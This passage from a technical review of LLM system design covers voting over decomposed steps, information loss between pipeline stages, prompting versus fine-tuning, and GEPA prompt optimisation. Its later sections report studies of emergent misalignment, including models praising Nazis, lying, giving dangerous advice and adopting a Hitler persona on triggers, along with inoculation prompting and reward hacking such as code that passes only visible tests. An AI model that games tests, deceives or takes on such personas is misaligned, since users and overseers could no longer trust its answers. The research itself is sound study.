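At 99% accuracy per step and without voting, 100 steps in a row succeed 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a million steps have practically no chance. Voting changes this quickly:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
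| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three to four adds only about one call per step, and the lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the actual run, gpt-4.1-mini made roughly one error per thousand answers, so a lead of three was enough.

In this calculation, splitting the task doesn't help without voting, because a million separate moves at 99% accuracy are as likely to fail as one long answer with the same accuracy per move. Splitting helps by making voting affordable, since two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a usable vote costs 2.7 times as much per step with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

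Discarding overlong or malformed answers also helped. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one, the model treated a disk underneath another as free to move, found three legal moves when the strategy should leave only one, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they clustered on particular steps. When a lenient program repaired malformed answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Constrained decoding would also have hidden the formatting errors that marked these answers as unreliable.

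### When votes fail together

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some answers treated the first disk in a list, disk 14, as the top one, which was disk 2. They then put disk 13 on that peg, which is illegal. Some of these answers wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win.

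Voting lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its success rate on that step to 23%. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as random redundancy and contrasts it with a deterministic check. A few lines of code could have rejected the move of disk 13, however many votes it had.

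Voting also works less well when errors have a common cause. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who usually err independently but are sometimes all affected by the same failure. If each voter is wrong 90% of the time in the 5% of cases with a shared failure, and 10% of the time otherwise, the majority is wrong in 5.1% of cases. With the same average error rate of 14% but no shared failures, the majority would be wrong in only 0.4% of cases. Adding more voters would not reduce the 5.1% much below 5%.

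The errors on the Hanoi puzzle were unusually independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, gpt-4.1-mini got no step wrong both times. In Vasileva's tests, errors were much less independent across repeated attempts at prompts with many rules.

The puzzle is favourable in other ways too. The steps are known in advance, the current position of the disks captures everything relevant about earlier moves, and a program can compare two answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can find one. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they had the model split the problem itself and vote on each split. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit pairs right. This is encouraging, but multiplication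 also has exact answers and a well-known method.

### What gets lost between stages

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a four-stage pipeline for mathematics problems. The first stage lists the quantities and the question, later stages work from that list, and the last one gives the answer in a fixed format. In the strict version, each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output, which may omit something it needs. In the full version, it also sees the original problem. Both versions use the same model, stage prompts and output token limit. The "decomposition tax" is the difference in accuracy between them.

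The table gives the results for four models on 200 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Previous output only | Problem shown to every stage | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Gemma 3's loss of 40.5 points was the largest in the main set of tests, but the loss was clearly above zero for 17 of the 20 models that ran this pipeline on MATH-500. All four models in the table did best with a single call. When every stage could see the problem, though, the three newer models scored only 3.5 to 5.5 points below their single-call results, so most of their loss from splitting came from missing information. gpt-oss-20B hit the token limit in 16 of its 200 single calls, so its real gap may be somewhat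 larger.

Several controls support this explanation. Because the full version has longer prompts, Bu and colleagues tried a placebo that replaced all but at most one word of the problem with blanks. It had at least 60% of the extra tokens but lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point on each of three models. They ran this control only on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the tax was 38.0 points when the model always chose the most likely token, 39.2 on average over 20 runs with random sampling, and 38.5 on a different type of graphics processor. Unreadable answers could not explain the tax either, since the scoring program could read at least 95.5% of the final answers on MATH-500. But nobody tested how accurate the strict version would be if it used the extra tokens for more reasoning or a second attempt.

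Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three quarters recovered only 15% to 40%. This makes sense, because removing one condition from a mathematics problem usually changes what is being asked.

### The wording of one stage

The tax depends largely on what information a stage passes to the next. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues changed only one stage's instruction. In the condensing version, the model had to report "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". In the preserving version, it also had to report "every relationship stated between them". Each version had two forms, one requiring a list and the other prose. The table gives the tax for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

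| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

An example problem from Zhou and colleagues shows how this can happen. Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. A stage that lists only the quantities might write "Elsa: 5, Anna: 2". The next stage would add these correctly and get 7 instead of 12. If the first stage wrote in prose instead, it would probably keep the detail that Anna has 2 more.

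When the output was a list, asking for the relationships lowered the tax for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. The word "numerical" was part of the problem, because it suits some mathematics questions poorly. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from every stage of the three-stage pipeline, the tax on the condensing list fell by 11.5 to 35 points in all seven models that had shown a tax. Similar rewording in the four-stage pipeline left the tax in place for four of five models.

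### Where to show the problem again

If a developer can show the original problem to only one later stage, that stage should come after the one that discards information, which will presumably keep discarding information however often it sees the original. Bu and colleagues tested a pipeline in which the second stage condensed the problem for the third. Showing the original problem to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second on all seven models and both benchmarks. With Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, showing it to the third stage recovered 23.5 points of accuracy, compared with 25 for showing it to every stage. Showing it to the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and the other six models also lost accuracy on MATH-500 this way.

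Bu and colleagues could not find a general rule for which stage most needs to see the original problem. They had predicted that a stage told to output only an expression would need it, while a stage free to reason could do without it. Before running two new pipelines, they committed to seven predictions, four of which tested this rule against a rival. Three of those four failed, and the fourth could not be scored. In one pipeline, showing Gemma 3 12B the problem again recovered 9 points at the expression-only stage and 46 points at the stage free to reason. Developers therefore have to test each stage separately.

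The study's history is also a reason for some caution. Bu and colleagues originally planned to test a classifier that would choose which stages should see the problem, and the tax was only a control for that experiment. They withdrew the plan's seven main predictions without scoring them, and report that their data contradict five of them. The main effect is far too large to be chance, but the more detailed claims about wording and position are based on fewer models.

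The tax may differ in size for larger models or other kinds of work, because the models tested had at most 24 billion weights and both main benchmarks are mathematical. On a task about the last letters of words, the tax was smaller in all four available comparisons. The strict version also removes more information than either founding design, because it drops the earlier answers along with the problem. Bu and colleagues think deployed systems often do this when prompt space is limited, but they don't show it.

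### One context or several

An earlier experiment also found that isolation lowers accuracy, but it found a benefit too. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave an early Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions. With ordinary chain of thought, it answered 86.0% correctly. When it wrote and answered subquestions in one shared context, it scored 85.6%. When it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, it scored 81.8%. All three beat the 79.7% it scored when given examples without reasoning.

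The 3.8-point drop between shared and separate contexts is much smaller than the losses Bu and colleagues found. In this design, the call that wrote the subquestions and the call that gave the final answer both saw the original question, so the isolation was less severe. The number of calls also changed, so the comparison can't measure the effect of isolation alone.

Separate contexts reduced the influence of irrelevant hints, because a call can't be affected by text that isn't in its prompt. When the question contained a misleading cue, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with chain of thought, 16.0 with subquestions in a shared context, and 3.6 with separate contexts. This could help the shop when a customer demands that a harmless complaint be marked urgent.

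Using separate contexts also made the final answer depend more on the written steps. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the answer changed 9.6% of the time with chain of thought and 33.6% with separate contexts. This makes the reasoning a better guide to how the model reached its answer, which was the aim of the experiment, but it also makes a real mistake in a step more likely to make the answer wrong.

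### When more steps raise the error

Even if no information gets lost, a task can have too many steps. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, analyse a model that reasons in a single context, where every step can see all the earlier ones. They treat a task as a choice among N possible answers. Under their assumptions, the error in a choice among m options grows as m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of dimensions the model needs to represent its input. If n equal steps lead to the answer, then N = mⁿ, and the total error is at most proportional to

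n · m^(2/d)

Since n = ln N / ln m, this is smallest when ln m = d/2, which gives

m* = e^(d/2) options per step, and n* = (2/d) · ln N steps

Take d = 4, so that the error of one step grows as the square root of m, and a task with 4,096 possible answers:

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
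| 12 | 2 | 17 |

The threshold m* is about 7.4 options here. Splitting a step with more options than this lowers the error up to a point, while splitting a step with fewer raises it. Choosing among four answers has a relative error of 2 in one step and 2.8 in two, so if d were 4 for the shop's emails, the model should choose among the four categories directly. Splitting also works best when the steps have equal numbers of options. For 64 answers, two choices among eight give a relative error of 5.7, while a choice among 32 followed by a choice between two gives 7.1.

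As predicted, extra steps hurt the performance of small transformers trained on artificial tasks when each step had few options and helped when each had many. The evidence from large models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues varied the prompts to make Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 reason at different lengths, and errors were mostly lowest at medium lengths. But the hardest group of competition problems showed no clear optimum, even though the researchers had chosen the groups to give the clearest signal. They acknowledge that these results don't prove an optimal length exists. The formula is also hard to apply, because a developer rarely knows d or the number of plausible answers.

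Errors add up in Nadgir and colleagues' setup, whereas MAKER removes most of them by voting before the next step begins. This explains why MAKER gained from giving each Hanoi move its own call even though a move has very few options, a result that may seem to conflict with the formula. When separate calls have no such correction, the best number of steps is probably lower than the formula suggests, because each additional interface between calls can also lose information.

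### What has to cross, and what can be checked

The number of interfaces can't be the most important factor, because MAKER succeeded with a million while Bu and colleagues' pipeline did badly with three. In MAKER, the position of the 20 disks and the previous move fully summarize the game so far, and every prompt repeats the rules and the strategy, whereas a list of numbers leaves out part of a mathematics problem. MAKER also catches most errors before they spread, while nothing in the mathematics pipeline stops a wrong expression from reaching the next stage.

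Later stages don't seem to be a dependable safeguard against earlier errors. *MASIF* (2026) traced intermediate errors in systems of cooperating models, called agents. The agent that made an error repaired it within the same turn or the next one in 20.3% of cases, and worked around it in another 14.3%. Leaving trivial errors aside, this local recovery was the main way the systems tolerated errors. A check is therefore probably most useful right after the stage that might fail.

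The shop can avoid most of the interface problem by giving the email to all three calls, so that none depends on another's output. A chain would be riskier. If one call summarised the kettle email as "customer wants a refund for a kettle" and the next judged the danger from that summary, the second call would have no information about the sparks. Including the email in the second prompt would fix this but add a few hundred tokens. None of these experiments tested whether a model follows the five rules better with three short prompts than with one long prompt, since they all measured whether the final answer was right.

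Different fields allow different checks. Code can check that the order number appears in the email. The category and the urgent field have only a few possible values, so the shop could decide them by voting. Yang and colleagues note that majority voting requires exact matches, which makes it a poor fit for summaries, since they almost never match word for word. They also note that it assumes the most frequent answer is correct. That assumption is weakest for the urgency rule. If the prompt leaves it unclear whether a sparking kettle counts as a danger, every vote is based on that same prompt, and a lead of three votes may only reflect a shared mistake.

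## Direct comparisons: the same data in the prompt or in the weights

A developer who has a set of worked examples or facts can put them in the prompt or train the model on them. Researchers have compared the two methods by giving the same model the same material both ways. Which works better depends mainly on whether the model is later given similar cases or has to draw new conclusions from the material. Their side effects can also differ, since training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's answers to unrelated questions.

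### What a fair comparison needs

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for a fair comparison. The task must have a precise definition, the two methods must get equal resources, and the measure must mean the same thing for both. Equal resources include the same model and data, with each method at its best settings. Fine-tuning depends on the number of epochs (passes through the data), while in-context learning depends on settings such as how often the prompt repeats each example. Computation is hard to equalise because fine-tuning uses most of it during training and in-context learning adds more to every request.

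Older studies reached opposite conclusions largely because they broke one of these conditions. According to Ghosh and colleagues, studies that favoured fine-tuning often compared models of different sizes or used different numbers of examples. Studies that favoured in-context learning often trained the fine-tuned model too little, such as for a single epoch.

Mosbach and colleagues (2023) ran a fairer test than most, and it favoured fine-tuning. But Ghosh and colleagues object that the test's measure was not comparable between the two methods, and that it used natural-language data such as MNLI, a public dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some models may have seen MNLI in pretraining, and it is hard to say how much one set of ordinary sentences differs from another. The choice of data can change the result. When Ghosh and colleagues ran both methods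 on MNLI, fine-tuning did better on material unlike the training data, but the two methods tied on artificial data.

A comparison can also use the same data for both methods and still show little. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, gave three small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, five film reviews labelled positive or negative. Fine-tuning reached 82% to 87% accuracy and prompting reached 49% to 54%. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the prompted models had learned practically nothing from the examples. The result shows that training can help a model that is too weak to learn from its prompt, but it doesn't apply to models that can learn from theirs.

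### Facts that run in one direction

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested what a model can infer from new facts. They invented the facts so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining, and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash either in the prompt or by fine-tuning.

One dataset came from earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "B's mother is A" fails to answer "Who is A's son?" The dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. For one group of celebrities, the training text always gave the name before the description. The researchers then gave the model the description and checked whether it assigned the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones. The model scored near 100% with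 the whole dataset in the prompt, but near zero after fine-tuning on it.

Near-zero accuracy is worse than guessing, which would get a quarter of the questions right. The training data also included celebrities whose names came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model had learned which names tend to come after a description, but not whom each description fits, so it always preferred a name it had seen in that position.

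The training objective suggests why this happens. Predicting each sentence from left to right raises

P(description | name)

while the reversed question depends on

P(name | description)

and nothing in the objective forces the two to agree. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can find it from either half. If the shop fine-tuned a model on the sentence "The accounts team handles refunds", the model might therefore still fail to answer who handles refunds. With the sentence in the system prompt, the question would be trivial.

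The gap was smaller with a hundred comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model was tested on how glon compare with femp. The nonsense words seem to be part of the reason, because in-context learning also got much worse on the celebrity dataset when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense.

Another test used syllogisms. The model received two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and later had to recognise that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, possibly because some conclusions can be reached through word associations alone, but in-context learning did much better.

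### Facts with other facts around them

Isolated facts are a hard case for fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and described it in 2,200 short documents. The categories were based on real ones, but nonsense words replaced every noun, verb and adjective. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals. If the training text says that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the model can conclude that eagles are birds from their wings as well as by reversing the first statement.

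In-context learning still did better overall, even though the researchers put only about an eighth of these documents in the prompt because the model did worse with longer contexts. The documents repeated many facts, so the prompt left out less than seven-eighths of the information. Neither method did well when the training data said only which larger category a category belonged to.

The remedy they propose uses in-context learning to produce better training data, in three steps:

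1. The model rephrases and reverses each training sentence.
2. With the full training set in its prompt, the model lists what follows from each document in combination with the others.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the original text together with these inferences.

This brought fine-tuning close to in-context learning on the celebrities, and in many of the other tests it beat in-context learning with the original data in the prompt. The extra computation happens once, before deployment, so later prompts can stay short. When a model needs the same facts for every request, such as a product catalogue, this seems much better than training on the bare text.

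The results come from one family of models, all now old. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. The advantage of putting the data in the prompt therefore depends on how well the model uses it.

### Learning an invented grammar

Ghosh and colleagues used a task with no facts at all. They wrote two artificial grammars and combined each with three sets of tokens, which gave six languages. In one of these, a valid string contains five or eight blocks built by rules such as:

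- a group is "3 1" or "1 2 3"
- another group is "8 7" or "9 8 7"
- another is "6 5" or "6 4 5"
- some blocks put these three groups in the order given here

Eighteen open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights received up to 1,024 sample strings, either as training data or in the prompt, with no instructions. Under the rules for these strings, "3 1 8 7 6 5" is a valid block and "3 1 8 7 6 2" is not.

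To compare the two methods, the researchers measured how well the loss separates valid strings from strings with a single token added, deleted or replaced. The score, AUC, is the probability that a random valid string gets a lower loss than a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The usual measure, average loss per token on new valid strings, was unsuitable because the loss also falls on nearly valid strings and depends on the prompt and the weights in ways unrelated to the grammar.

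| Model family | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns use different numbers of examples (1 to 1,024 for fine-tuning, at most 32 in the prompt), so they can be used to compare how much results vary between model families, but not to compare the two methods. Fine-tuning worked about equally well across models, and every model passed 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. In-context learning results varied far more, and neither a model's size nor its age predicted them well. Mistral-7B did better than Mistral-12B, and Llama-2-7B did better than Llama-3.1-8B.

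With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning beat in-context learning in most models, and the lead grew as examples were added. Only a few models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, did nearly as well with in-context learning. In-context learning was also much more sensitive than fine-tuning to which tokens were used for the same grammar, and it did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining.

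The researchers then changed one to five grammar rules and tested the models on the altered languages. The two methods tied, mostly because both failed on all but the language with one changed rule. Ghosh and colleagues recommend in-context learning for such cases because it leaves the model's general abilities intact. That argument is reasonable, but their scores show no advantage for in-context learning.

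### Why these results are compatible

In the grammar test, the models had to recognise more strings like those they had trained on, whereas in the reversal test the model had to reach a conclusion that the training text implied but never stated. Supervised fine-tuning makes the training text more probable, so it should work better on the grammar test than on the reversal test. Neither method could work out the altered grammars, which is unsurprising because sample strings of one language don't reveal which rules someone will change.

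The models also differed. Ghosh and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion weights and no instruction tuning, while Lampinen and colleagues used a commercial model that handled long prompts well. The result for Flash-8B fits this explanation, as does the effect of unfamiliar words, which weakened in-context learning in both studies.

*Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* (ICLR 2026) offers a possible reason, based on the internal representations of medium-sized models. With examples in the prompt, these representations keep rich information about the input, but the model's expectations from pretraining have a stronger influence. This agrees with the Bayesian account, on which a prompt only shifts probability among tasks the model has already learned. Supervised fine-tuning suppresses features that don't matter for the training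 task. That could explain why it generalises worse from few examples, since a new question may depend on a feature that was irrelevant to the training examples.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the losses on individual strings under the two methods. After a few examples, mostly the same strings had low or high losses under both. The correlation fell as the models learned the language better, so equal scores don't mean that the two methods have taught the model the same thing.

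This favours training on emails and records if the shop has many of them and expects more of the same kind. Facts that the model must combine, or that someone may ask about in a different way, are safer in the prompt.

### When a narrow habit spreads

Fine-tuning can also generalise too far. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On questions unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed it most strongly.

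Two control experiments suggested that the apparent intent of the examples mattered. Training on secure code caused no such change, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security lesson.

Insecure code is not the only cause of emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning on bad advice in many fields, and in o3-mini, a reasoning model, after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice. Further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on the tests used.

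Dubiński and colleagues showed that tests with ordinary questions can miss much of a model's misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked eight open questions, such as what the model would wish for. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resemble the training data, the shares rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, they were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

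The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. GPT-4o trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip. When the remark was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Training on harmless data afterwards helped much more than mixing it in. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the Python prompt was about 0.4%.

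Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this spread is predictable. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer with the strongest correlation. But the pattern held across many layers and was nearly absent in the original models (−0.07).

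The rate of misalignment also depended on format, falling by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in another form, such as bad medical advice as lines of code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that misalignment also spread unevenly in OLMo 3 7B, which gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training. After training on wrong career advice, the model gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, and less often to questions about its own views or everyday relationships.

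### The same kind of examples in a prompt

Bad examples from a narrow domain can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions when they are in the prompt, but whether they do depends on the model and on how the prompt presents them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports before an unrelated question. One version of the prompt presented the advice as earlier answers in a pattern for the model to continue, and another presented the same text as documents for it to consult.

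Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often when the advice appeared as answers to continue than when the same advice appeared as documents. The gap was 30.0 percentage points for the finance examples and 31.6 for the sports examples, and the documents produced misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers removed every test question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points for finance, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none.

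The documents caused misaligned answers once the prompt asked the model to continue in their style. For the finance examples, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0%. Safe documents with the same request produced none, so the effect required both bad content and a request to imitate it.

A system prompt could also cancel the effect. Liu and colleagues found that user messages asking the model to adopt the bad pattern produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When they added a system prompt that marked the block as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each condition was misaligned. They didn't test attacks designed to get around this defence.

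Adding more examples to the prompt didn't make the problem steadily worse. With Gemini, the gap for finance was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts as the model refused more often.

These experiments don't establish that the same examples have narrower effects in a prompt than in the weights, because none of them compared the two methods with identical examples. The fine-tuning studies used thousands of examples, mostly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while Liu and colleagues used eight on newer models. Li and colleagues compared both methods on the same four models, but their prompts contained openly evil answers or a direct instruction to be evil, while their fine-tuning data contained insecure code. Their fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data (an average correlation of −0.75). Prompted misbehaviour didn't follow the same consistent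 pattern. The average correlation was +0.43 with evil examples in the prompt and −0.08 with an evil instruction, though the latter ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 between models.

### An instruction that is present only during training

A prompt can also change what training puts into the weights. In October 2025, two groups described inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training data, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

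In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to mathematics questions. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and often in capitals. When the examples included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal letters.

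Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The arithmetic of the loss shows how this could work. Let P be the probability that the model answers in Spanish, and z = ln(P / (1 − P)) its log-odds. The loss on a Spanish example is −log P, and the strength with which it pushes z upwards is

1 − P

If P is 0.01 without the instruction, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises P to 0.95, the push is 0.05, about twenty times weaker. Capital letters remain unlikely, so the model still learns them. Lampinen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model may learn less from a sentence if earlier sentences in the document already make it likely.

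Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 on three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd preferences in art and music. The inoculated models still learned the narrow habit in their training data, such as writing insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four other problems:

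| Unwanted habit | Model |
|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B, Mixtral |
| Better ratings for any restaurant review that mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong solution | Gemma 2B |
| Insulting replies in online debates | Qwen 2 7B |

In each case, some instructions reduced the habit while mostly preserving the skill the model learned from the data. Two of the four instructions for the coding task made Qwen write more correct solutions than before, even though every training example showed cheating. For the other habits, and for Mixtral on the coding task, the more strongly an instruction brought out the habit before training, the better it tended to suppress it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

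Surprise probably explains only part of the effect. None of the instructions made the original Qwen model cheat, yet they still worked as inoculation. Small wording changes also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong solutions far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt and testing without it. The prompt's content must also matter, because irrelevant instructions worked much worse in the tests by Wichers and colleagues.

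The shop could try this if its old records had a known flaw, such as staff marking emails as urgent whenever a customer demanded it. It would train the model on those records with the instruction "Mark the email as urgent if the customer demands it", then use the model with the shop's normal rule. Correcting the records would be safer but might take much longer.

### What brings the trait back

An inoculated model can still show the trait if a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs. When the researchers reused that instruction in the test, the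 rate rose to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates, though these varied greatly between training runs. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back.

Harmless instructions could have the same effect after inoculation against insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called them "a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model did not. The control experiment with insecure code for legitimate purposes had a similar weakness. When the question came with a note about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

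In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that similar wording is an incomplete guide to such triggers. Prompts were more likely to bring a trait back if they produced internal states like those produced by the inoculation prompt. Even an invented word doesn't isolate the trait completely. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tied the unwanted behaviour to a made-up quarantine token, but the ordinary word "quarantine" in a system prompt still raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions close to the training data, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others.

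The problem is smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in most reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions with an inoculation prompt, then repeated that prompt in the test. About 22% of its test answers were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, compared with about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, related prompts had no visible effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

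According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe the method as part of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But Wong and colleagues (2026) found that it protects only partially against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring during reinforcement learning.

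## Direct comparisons: a better prompt or trained weights for the same goal

A developer who can score a model's answers can use the scores to search for a better prompt or to train the model's weights with reinforcement learning. Published comparisons differ on which works better, and much of the difference probably comes from how long the training ran.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a prompt optimiser that learns from written criticism. GEPA spends a fixed budget of rollouts, which are trial runs of the system on one case, each followed by scoring:

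1. The program picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the developer's own.
2. It runs the system with that prompt on a few training cases. It records the model's reasoning, the output, the score and any text that the scoring produced, such as an error message.
3. A language model reads these records, explains in words what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. The program runs the revised prompt on the same cases. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and the program also scores it on a separate validation set.
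5. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

If the shop's model marked the kettle email as not urgent, the criticism might be that sparks are dangerous even if the customer only asks for money back. The revised prompt would then include that rule.

To choose which prompt to revise in step 1, GEPA first keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation case, unless another prompt does at least as well on every case. It then picks one at random, favouring prompts that lead on many cases. A prompt that handles refunds best can therefore survive beside one that handles faults best, and later revisions can build on either. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the current best prompt.

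The resulting prompts can be long and specific. One task requires two Wikipedia searches, and the original instruction for the second search only named the input and output fields. GEPA's version tells the model to look for whatever the first search missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region.

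### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. As in the earlier example of four records for the kettle email, GRPO makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. GRPO uses only the score, so an answer that failed because of a missing bracket and one based on a misunderstanding of the question may both get zero, whereas GEPA's critic can distinguish between the two errors.

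The table gives the final test scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for every task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
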